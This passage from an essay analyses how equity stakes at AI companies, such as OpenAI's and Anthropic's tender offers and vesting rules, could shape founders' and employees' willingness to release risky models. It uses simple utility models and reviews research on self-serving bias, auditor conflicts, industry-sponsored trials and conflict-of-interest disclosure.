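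A company can respond with a retention grant, which is extra equity for an existing employee that vests only if they stay. If Lena's employer gave her another $4 million of RSUs over four years, she would give up all $4 million by resigning the next day. An employee forfeits the most of a retention grant by leaving right after receiving it, and less as the units vest.

Companies can also let staff sell more of the shares they already have. Ghaffary suggests that the October 2025 sale could help OpenAI's staff turn down offers like Meta's. Smalera argues that tender offers have become a form of pay, designed to keep the few people rivals most want. He points out that companies repeat them and that much of the money goes to a small group at the top. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked it to, which suggests that demand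 for the shares mattered too. Smalera also writes for a company that deals in private shares, and he concedes a simpler explanation: people who joined in 2018 deserved a return after eight years, and without an IPO, a tender was the way to provide it.

By abolishing its vesting cliff, OpenAI lowered the cost of leaving, but only during an employee's first year. The table shows how much of a $6 million grant an employee would keep on leaving under each of the three vesting rules OpenAI used in 2025. The grant is assumed to vest monthly over four years, after any cliff.

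| Time of resignation | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 months | Nothing | Nothing | $625,000 |
| After 11 months | Nothing | $1.38 million | $1.38 million |
| After 13 months | $1.63 million | $1.63 million | $1.63 million |

With the six-month cliff, a new employee who found something alarming in the fifth month could gain $750,000 by waiting a few weeks to resign. Without a cliff, staying another month would earn them $125,000. xAI's similar change would have affected its new staff in a similar way.

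Competition for staff makes it cheaper to leave for a rival and more expensive to leave the industry. A rival that wants Lena can replace her unvested units with its own shares and add more, so she may lose nothing by moving. In its tenders, OpenAI once penalised former staff who had joined competitors, but it had loosened those rules by the 2024 sale, according to Goldman. A university, a charity or a government department can't match millions of dollars in stock, so a researcher who leaves the industry gives up more as the companies bid up pay. Someone who left one company because of its safety record might therefore be drawn to another AI company and acquire a similar stake there.

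### Equity for safety researchers

Safety researchers very probably receive the same kinds of equity as other technical staff. OpenAI offered shares to its head of preparedness, whose job was to deal with severe risks. Cameron cites an estimate that Anthropic's IPO made nearly every employee a millionaire, which makes it unlikely that a large group of its researchers had no shares. Anthropic also planned to issue special voting stock to all employees except the co-founders, with no stated exception for safety staff.

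This evidence does not show whether safety researchers get as much equity as engineers of the same rank, because Anthropic did not break down its awards by job. The value of a grant depends so much on when the employee joined that two safety researchers doing the same work could easily have holdings as unequal as Omar's and Lena's.

### What happens when employees cash out

Selling shares makes an employee less dependent on the company's next valuation, but a cap on sales leaves people with the largest holdings almost as dependent on it as before. Suppose that an OpenAI employee had $40 million in vested shares in October 2025 and sold $30 million, the most allowed. A 10% fall in the share price would then have cost them $1 million instead of $4 million. A colleague who had $300 million and sold the same amount would have lost $27 million instead of $30 million.

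Some OpenAI staff reduced their holdings further by giving shares away. Particle.news reports that many moved their remaining holdings into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and pay out to charities later. Donors can't take the money back. A fall in the share price would then reduce their gifts but not their own wealth, though they might still care a great deal about how much they can give.

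A sale can also make staying more attractive. Employees may reasonably doubt a valuation until someone buys shares at that price, and the next grant looks more like real money once colleagues have made millions from a sale. Some of OpenAI's early grants have risen more than a hundredfold in value, according to Particle.news, and new recruits can see how much the people who waited gained. Anthropic employees who sold in April 2026 soon learned how much they had given up, which could persuade them to keep their shares next time.

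The balance between these effects depends partly on how the company treats people who leave. In OpenAI's 2024 sale, former employees could count on selling only $2 million of shares, out of a $10 million limit, if too many people wanted to sell. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could therefore get $8 million more from that sale by staying. If current and former staff can sell on equal terms, staying doesn't let employees sell more of their vested shares in a future tender. A pending sale may also make staff reluctant to disrupt the company. People raised this possibility when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, while a tender offer was pending.

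Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, to find out how much the money matters to them, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The question may put off some people who are interested only in the shares, but most candidates can guess what the company wants to hear. Employees' behavior after selling shares would be more informative, but OpenAI has not published how many of the 75 staff who sold $30 million of shares stayed, or whether they became more willing to oppose a release.

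## In theory, how does a private stake change the risk a person would accept?

A founder with $20 billion in shares and a researcher with $2 million would both lose money if their company held back a model, and both would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Each therefore has a financial reason to release the model, but also a reason to hold it back if it might cause such a catastrophe. We can use simple algebra to work out which reason is stronger for someone who sees the danger accurately.

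### The threshold for proceeding

The threshold for proceeding is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still go ahead. Suppose someone can either release a model or stop it, and releasing it would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*. If the release goes well, the person gains *g* and everyone else together gains *B*. If it goes badly, the person loses *L* and everyone else together loses *D*. All four are amounts of utility, meaning how much an outcome matters to the people it affects, compared with stopping the model. The person gives other people's gains and losses a weight *a*, which is 0 for someone completely selfish and 1 for someone who cares about each stranger as much as themselves.

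The expected benefit of a release is then (1 − *p*)(*g* + *aB*), and the expected harm is *p*(*L* + *aD*). The person goes ahead as long as the benefit is larger. The two are equal when *p* reaches

threshold = (*g* + *aB*) / (*g* + *aB* + *L* + *aD*).

Society's threshold counts everyone equally. One person's gains and losses hardly matter among eight billion people, so the threshold is *B* / (*B* + *D*), where *B* is the benefit and *D* is the damage. If the damage would be 19 times as large as the benefit, society should accept a risk of up to 5%.

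A larger stake increases *g*, so it always raises the holder's own threshold, but it raises it above society's only if *g*/*L* is greater than *B*/*D*, meaning that the person has more to gain, relative to what they could lose, than other people do. Caring about others brings a person's threshold closer to society's but never moves it to the other side, because this condition doesn't depend on *a*. Even a completely selfish person would choose society's threshold if their ratio of gains to losses were the same as everyone else's.

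Economists usually worry about cases in which *L* is close to zero. A factory owner who lives upstream of the factory doesn't drink the water it pollutes, and if the owner is also selfish, the formula gives a threshold of 100%. Many harms from AI are like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on third parties or is hard to trace. Human extinction is different, because a founder who causes it also dies. However, the founder would collect billions if the gamble succeeded, while most of the other people at risk would not.

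### An employee and a founder

Suppose both people are completely selfish, so *a* is 0 and the threshold is *g* / (*g* + *L*). Suppose also that being alive with wealth *W* has a utility of 10 + ln(*W* / $1 million), and death has a utility of 0. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

The number 10 sets the value of life relative to money. A person with $1 million would lose 0.01 units of utility from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, about the same as from losing $10,000, so they value their life at about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) gives the same figure for the value that US policymakers place on a life.

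Suppose an employee has $1 million and would gain $10 million from a release. Stopping leaves the employee with a utility of 10, and a successful release gives 10 + ln(11), or about 12.4. The gain is 2.4 and the possible loss is 10, so the employee would accept a risk of up to 2.4 / 12.4, or about 19%.

A founder would keep $14 billion by going ahead and $1.4 billion by stopping. Those fortunes have utilities of about 19.5 and 17.2. Going ahead therefore offers a gain of 2.3 against a possible loss of 17.2, so the founder would accept a risk of up to about 12%.

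The founder stands to gain more than a thousand times as many dollars as the employee but accepts less risk. Both would become roughly ten times richer, which is worth about the same to each, but the founder has a more comfortable life to lose. The employee's gain could pay for a house, security for the family and the freedom never to work again, all of which the founder can already afford with $1.4 billion. If the founder stood to gain only $10 million, the founder's threshold would be 0.04%.

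These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Employee's threshold | Founder's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 12% |
| Life with $1 million is worth 5 units instead of 10 | 32% | 16% |
| Life with $1 million is worth 20 units | 11% | 8% |
| Extra money loses its value much faster | 8% | 0.006% |
| Every extra dollar is worth as much as the last | 50% | 90% |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten, at random | 71% | 57% |

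In the fourth row, the utility of wealth is 11 − ($1 million / *W*), which can never exceed 11. A person with $1.4 billion is already so close to this ceiling that another $12.6 billion would add almost no utility. The fifth row has no ceiling, and the founder would accept almost any gamble. Extra personal spending usually matters less to people as they get richer, but some want money for influence, for rank among other billionaires or to give away, and those uses may not lose their appeal so quickly. The risk a founder would accept could therefore depend more on what the money is for than on how much there is.

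The last row assumes that survivors are as wealthy as they would have been if the person had stopped the model. Fear for one's own life does much less to deter a person from risking a disaster that most people would survive.

The 12% figure for the founder also rests on the assumption that stopping would wipe out 90% of the founder's fortune. In the textbook model of share prices, a one-year pause by every company would cost an Anthropic founder about 9% of a $28.9 billion holding. If the pause removed all the danger, a selfish founder would refuse it only if the danger was below about 0.5%.

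### How much risk should society accept?

Whether 19% or 12% is too high depends on how much risk society itself would accept, which *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) tried to calculate. In Jones's example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. As people get richer, more growth adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable. They should stop using AI when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk.

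In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Jones finds that if the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction and utility is logarithmic, as in the employee's example, people should use it for 40 years. Their consumption would rise 55-fold, and they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as in the fourth row of the table, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption about utility.

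Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for permanent growth of 10% a year. It is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, which is above both the employee's and the founder's thresholds. When extra consumption loses value faster, it is 4.9%, between the employee's 8% and the founder's 0.006%. The comparison is rough, because the two examples count only the money from shares. Employees and founders would also benefit from the growth, like everyone else, and counting that would raise their thresholds. Jones concludes from the model that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives on faster growth.

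If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and also finds that high risks are often worth accepting. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

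People who expect AI to reduce their own risk of dying have a selfish reason to deploy it, even without shares. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, waiting makes AI safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and humanity otherwise faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity should go ahead once the risk from AI is down to about 1%. A person who faces a 1% chance of dying each year, and expects AI to remove it, would go ahead at about 9%. An ageing chief executive with no equity might therefore accept more risk than a young one with billions.

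### How much does concern for other people matter?

Suppose society's threshold is 5% and each of eight billion people would lose 10 units of utility by dying. The selfish employee's threshold is 19%. If the employee gives each stranger a billionth of their own weight, the threshold drops to about 7%. If the weight is a millionth, the threshold is 5.002%, so the $10 million has almost no effect.

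Someone who values a stranger's life at one millionth of their own would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a stranger. Most people would probably do at least that. A person who understood the danger and cared about others even this much would therefore not knowingly accept much more risk for money. This calculation assumes that eight billion deaths matter eight billion times as much as one, though people's feelings don't usually grow in proportion to the numbers. Still, it suggests that a stake is more likely to do harm by biasing people's beliefs than by making them knowingly risk everyone's lives for money.

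### Who pays when things go wrong?

Share options can reward a gamble that is bad for the company. Suppose a share costs $100 and a release will move the price to $150 or $30, with equal probability. The average is $90, so someone who holds shares or RSUs should prefer not to release. An option to buy at $100 pays $50 if the release succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $25, and it pays nothing if the price stays at $100. Its holder should prefer the release. Early Anthropic employees have much less reason to gamble this way, because their exercise prices are so low that they would lose almost as much as a shareholder if the price fell.

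Ordinary shares have a similar feature, because shareholders can lose what their shares are worth but aren't legally liable for the company's remaining debts. Suppose that a release would add $15 billion to the value of a $100 billion company but might cause an accident that did $400 billion of damage. Shareholders could lose at most $100 billion, so they would gain on average if the risk of an accident were below 15/115, or 13%. If they had to pay for all the damage, the risk would have to be below 15/415, or about 4%. Each founder would also keep the $280 million from the IPO, less tax, if an accident bankrupted Anthropic.

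Limited liability protects shareholders only if the damage is larger than the company can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but that startups might go bankrupt, including Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since gathered more than $130 billion in cash, so limited liability would now protect its shareholders only in a much larger disaster.

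Trout expected limited liability to be the main problem but concluded that competition and overconfidence were probably worse. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it fits the algebra for extinction, where nobody would survive to sue.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers bear only part of the harm they cause and are more optimistic than the public. In their model, making developers pay for the harm is not enough, because developers who think an accident is very unlikely will also think they are unlikely to pay for one.

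### When can the holder sell?

Suppose a release would raise the share price by 10% at once but carry a 20% chance of a scandal within three years that would leave the shares worth 40% of their pre-release price. An employee who had to hold the shares for three years would expect to lose 4%. An employee who could sell next month would gain 10% and leave the risk to the buyer.

This works only if buyers don't know about the danger. If they did, they would pay less for the shares, and the employee would bear the cost at the time of the sale. But the people who test a company's models often know about problems before investors do. An approaching IPO or the end of a lock-up therefore gives insiders a reason to postpone bad news until they have sold. Vesting can have the opposite effect, because an employee whose shares vest over the next four years will still own many of them if an accident happens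 in the third year.

Managers may focus on the short term even if they own no shares. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that managers usually hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. An accident expected once in a century will probably happen when someone else holds the post.

### One employee against the company

Most employees can't stop a release themselves. They can object, and an objection may cost them a great deal while changing very little.

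Ruth, the safety researcher, had $6 million after her company's tender offer, half of it in unvested units. Suppose she believes that a new model has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that she would lose her job and her unvested units if she objected to its release. If she were completely selfish and had the same utility of wealth as the employee above, she would object only if she thought that doing so had at least a 56% chance of stopping the release. One researcher among hundreds will rarely be that confident.

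Her colleagues may be making the same calculation. If fifty of them objected together, they might well stop the release, and the company could hardly dismiss them all. But each would prefer that the others take the risk of objecting. The company could then release a model that most of its safety researchers privately considered too dangerous.

Concern for others changes this result too. If Ruth gave each stranger a millionth of the weight she gives herself, and society's threshold was 5%, a chance of success below one in a thousand would justify speaking up. If she still stayed silent, it might be because she doubted her own judgment or thought her objection had no chance of success.

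### What if a rival would go ahead anyway?

The calculations so far assume that stopping removes the danger. But if the founder stops and a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the founder gives up the money and may die anyway. If there is a 50% chance of that release, the highest risk the selfish founder would accept rises from 12% to 21%. At a 90% chance it is 57%, and if the founder is certain that a rival would release the model, any gain is enough reason to go ahead. The founder's beliefs about rivals can therefore affect the decision more than the size of the fortune does.

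*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this effect. Two players race for a prize that only the winner receives, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. The harm is then the same whether a player wins or loses, so it cancels out of the decision about when to move. In the model, even the risk of an enormous catastrophe would not deter the players.

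The argument depends on each player expecting the other to go ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that choose between advancing and pausing while safety research progresses at a steady rate. A firm that pauses can benefit because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster and may pause too. When the firms are level with each other and their models are not too far ahead of safety research, both pause. They race only once their models are further ahead of it. Whether a shared danger restrains competitors therefore depends on whether they can react to each other in time.

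*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition could affect the speed and risk of AI development. In its model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would be 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a single company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

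In Gan's calculations, most of the extra danger comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Equity gives founders and staff a personal financial stake in winning it. But a founder who wanted to win for prestige, or because they trusted their own company more than its rivals, could race just as hard without owning any shares.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also take too much risk even if none of its members is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step is taken more often than their pooled judgment would support, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. In one of their examples, the landowner Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done earlier but hadn't.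 The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that five AI developers each estimate the danger of a new kind of model. The true risk is 10%. Their estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each developer goes ahead if its estimate is below 5%, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%. There is therefore about a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead, although all five want to avoid any risk above 5%.

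Now suppose one developer's leaders own so many shares that they would accept a risk of up to 10%. That developer would go ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead would rise to 75%. The result would be the same if the leaders kept the 5% threshold but their shares led them to underestimate the danger by 5 percentage points.

Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a release would be 16% with equal thresholds and 50% if one developer had a threshold of 10%. The curse would disappear, but the developer with the higher threshold would matter even more, because it would go ahead in many cases where all the others held back.

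Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a larger margin of safety or agree to a vote. Without a vote, each of the five developers would have to wait for a risk estimate below about 0.9% to bring the chance of a release back down to 16%. If they all accepted a majority vote, the chance of a release would be 3%, or 7% if one developer's threshold were raised to 10%.

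Bostrom and colleagues also consider an objection to this advice. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret. If he had followed the majority, the public would not have learned their contents. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could also include people who were unable to act, many of whom might have supported the leak. The same choice about whom to include arises over AI, where a vote among five developers would leave out almost everyone whose life was at risk.

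## Does a financial stake change what people believe?

A financial stake could lead someone to underestimate how dangerous a model is and release it, even if they would never knowingly accept more danger for money. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or reaching a belief partly because it is pleasant or profitable to hold, usually without noticing. When the belief favours the person's own side in a dispute, psychologists often call it self-serving bias.

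An employee who owns many shares and calls the company's models safe may sincerely believe this because of the shares, may be hiding doubts, or may have been optimistic before receiving any shares. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning stakes at random and by paying people for accurate answers that nobody else will see.

### Predicting a judge's award

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of students a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played each party, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each student guessed how much a judge had awarded based on the same material, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes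 that passed without an agreement.

Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case. The motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 higher than the drivers, and 28% of these pairs never settled. Other pairs read the case and made their guesses before learning their roles. The gap between their guesses was about $6,900, small enough to be due to chance, and only 6% failed to settle.

The order matters because people who know their side can read the evidence selectively. In his MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains the hypothesis that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after forming it. A safety researcher at an AI company normally receives shares before seeing any test results, and so resembles the students who learned their roles first.

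The students had a reason to guess accurately, and those who guessed badly often paid legal fees as a result, so their errors were probably sincere. Roles were assigned at random, so students didn't end up on a side because of views they already held. But Autor advises caution because the subjects were inexperienced, the stakes were low, and the subjects may have been trying to please the experimenters.

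Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful. Kaplan and Ruffle, in *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, had earlier argued that most experiments failed to separate self-serving bias from strategic behaviour. They tested people's beliefs about how rational others are and found very little bias once they controlled for strategy.

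In *Creating Convergence*, a follow-up with 98 business students, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of the students to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The average gap between the two sides fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

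### Taking a side without being paid for it

People can become biased towards a side even if they gain no money when it wins. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court argument in groups of three. One student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a judge. Afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. In most of the classes, the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

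Some students also got a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Spamann points out that the 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

Experienced debaters show the same tendency. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed participants at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters' factual beliefs and confidence shifted towards their assigned side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

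These results complicate the case against equity. An employee who spends months building a model and defending it to colleagues may come to believe in it even without owning any shares. Conversely, a safety researcher, whose job is to find dangers, may become too ready to see them.

### Auditors and the companies that hire them

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them, so they resemble a safety researcher whose employer wants to release a model. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed that conflicts of interest compromise professionals gradually, often without their noticing, a process the paper calls moral seduction.

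In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five difficult cases in which the rules allowed more than one answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Their own valuations also favoured the company slightly, but that difference could have been due to chance. The auditors earned nothing for accuracy and knew the cases were hypothetical, so some may have been acting out their role.

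A second experiment tested private beliefs more directly. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company that was for sale. After giving advice, the agents wrote a private valuation for the experimenter, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate. The panel had valued the company at $14 million, but the sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Because the bonus rewarded accuracy, these errors seem to have been sincere.

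How the agents were paid made much less difference than which side they represented. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped the client would reward them with future business. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of these arrangements on private valuations. But only 56 agents were divided among six groups, and the sums were a few dollars, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

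Moore and colleagues suggest a reason money might bias beliefs less than loyalty does. People paid to take a side can tell themselves they did it for the money, so, unlike people who took the side for other reasons, they don't need to change their beliefs to justify what they said. If this is right, an employee who openly works for the shares could judge a model more clearly than one devoted to the company's mission.

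The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, which paid every agent a fixed fee, 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

### Money without a side to argue

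Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, isolated the effect of money by testing people who had no position to argue for. He showed 145 Oxford students charts that he said were of past wheat prices, and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. Half were "farmers", who usually earned £1 more for each extra £1,000 in the final price, and half were "bakers", who earned £1 less. All of them also earned a bonus for accurate predictions, and none could affect the price.

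On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, a gap of just under 4% of the possible range. The average excludes 13 students who admitted to misreporting their best guess. Some students may also have hedged by predicting a price that was bad for them, so that a bonus would make up for the loss. Hedging would make the measured bias smaller than the true bias.

| Students or charts compared | Farmers' predictions minus bakers' |
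|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus of up to £1 | £298 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £2 | £569 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £5 | £645 |
| Charts students felt more certain about | £269 |
| Charts students felt less certain about | £635 |

A larger bonus for accuracy did not remove the bias. The gap grew, though possibly by chance. According to one leading theory, people choose how much to deceive themselves by weighing the pleasure of hope against the harm of being wrong. If so, the gap should have shrunk to a fifth of its size when the bonus rose fivefold, but the data were inconsistent with that. The students apparently believed what they wrote, and since Mayraz assigned the roles at random, selection can't explain the difference.

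The gap between farmers and bakers was £260 among students whose earnings depended half as much on the price, compared with £495 among the rest, but the first group had too few students to tell whether the difference was real. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a bigger stake causes a bigger bias, the question that matters most in comparing a founder with a recent hire.

Losses may distort beliefs more than gains do. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to recognise patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock or loss, especially when the images were ambiguous. This wishful thinking disappeared when a pattern could instead bring a monetary gain. Employees who already think of their shares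 as their own money may see a falling price as a loss, which would make this result more relevant to them.

### Bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later accused bankers of knowing that house prices would collapse. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by comparing the personal home transactions of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

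The managers bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses during the boom, when anyone expecting a crash should have sold or at least put off buying. Their property investments did worse than those of the comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the average manager was unaware of the bubble. In Tuck School of Business's *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests asking whether the bankers got so caught up in the hype that they missed the warning signs.

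This is good evidence that the typical manager did not knowingly distort the truth, though a minority may have seen the crash coming. It is much weaker evidence that pay caused the mistake, because the managers chose to work in the mortgage business, and people who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to do so. An early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reports that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. Working with property therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the error, but the lawyers had also chosen their work.

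A house is also an imperfect measure of what its owner believes about prices. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise somewhat flimsy, and as its title says, even people who were pessimistic about housing bought big homes. A family may want more space whatever it expects the market to do. Similarly, AI employees who keep shares they could sell probably expect the company to grow, but they could still think its models are dangerous.

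### Trials that companies pay for

Drug companies often pay for the trials that test their own products. A Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most of these measures, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

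When makers of antipsychotics paid for trials against each other's drugs, 90% of the trials favoured the sponsor's own product, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The pattern in the title can't be explained by companies sponsoring better drugs, because the three drugs can't each be better than the next. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same sets of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, and found that a drug looked more effective when its manufacturer had paid.

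Much of the effect Oostrom found came from companies' choices about which trials to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records. The regulator judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in a journal. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive.

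Someone at a company must decide not to publish a failed trial, so this looks more like knowing distortion than the farmers' predictions do. But a manager might sincerely believe that a failed trial was badly designed and that a successful one wasn't. The drug studies don't measure what any individual believed, and the sponsor is a company, not a person with shares. They do show that a body of research can mislead people even if each experiment follows good scientific practice. An AI company could mislead people in the same way by choosing which dangers to test for and which findings to release.

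### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Journals, regulators and companies often require people to disclose conflicts of interest so that others can allow for the bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how disclosure can go wrong. In an experiment with 147 people, some participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance. Others examined the jar closely and advised the guessers.

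When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20, or about $24 if the guessers knew about this incentive. The guessers allowed for the conflict of interest, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $14 to $17 without disclosure and to $18 with it, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings at the expense of the guessers it was supposed to protect.

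The extra exaggeration was at least partly deliberate. Advisers may have raised their figures because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned.

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers choose whether to take on a conflicting incentive, and more of them refused it if they would have to disclose it. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers had a strong duty to put their clients first, as in medicine. But the people who receive a disclosure may ignore it. When John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) told some of a medical journal's reviewers about authors' financial conflicts, the reviewers' ratings of the papers barely changed.

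An AI founder who discloses a $20 billion stake can't easily avoid the conflict of interest the way Sah and Loewenstein's advisers could. A director or regulator can learn from the disclosure that the founder's view of a model may be biased, but not how much to adjust for the bias.

### Judging a catastrophe that has never happened

Almost all the people in these experiments were judging something that had a known answer, such as a judge's award or a price. Even then, feedback may not correct the bias. Babcock and colleagues doubt that people would learn much from losing in court, because they would need many defeats to accept that the fault was theirs and not the judge's. If people underestimated the risk of human extinction, no one would survive the event to learn from it, and people learn very little from AI releases that go well. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that every new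 model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and that none carries any risk. After ten releases without a disaster, they should still give the 1% theory a probability of about 47%.

The evidence about such a catastrophe is also ambiguous, and ambiguity increased wishful thinking in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues and more than doubled it in Mayraz's. Mayraz suggests treating disagreement among informed experts as a sign of how much room there is for bias, and they disagree widely about the danger from AI. The bias could run in either direction, since a critic who has built a reputation on warnings may also want to be right. People with large stakes can still acknowledge the danger. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation as high as 25%, though nobody knows what figure he would give if he owned no shares.

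It is tempting to think that people will be careful about a danger that could kill them. The previous section showed that this is true of selfish people who see the danger accurately. But if people see less of what they fear, the threat to their own lives could make them less accurate. In Mayraz's model, a person shifts the odds towards an outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with how much better it would be for them:

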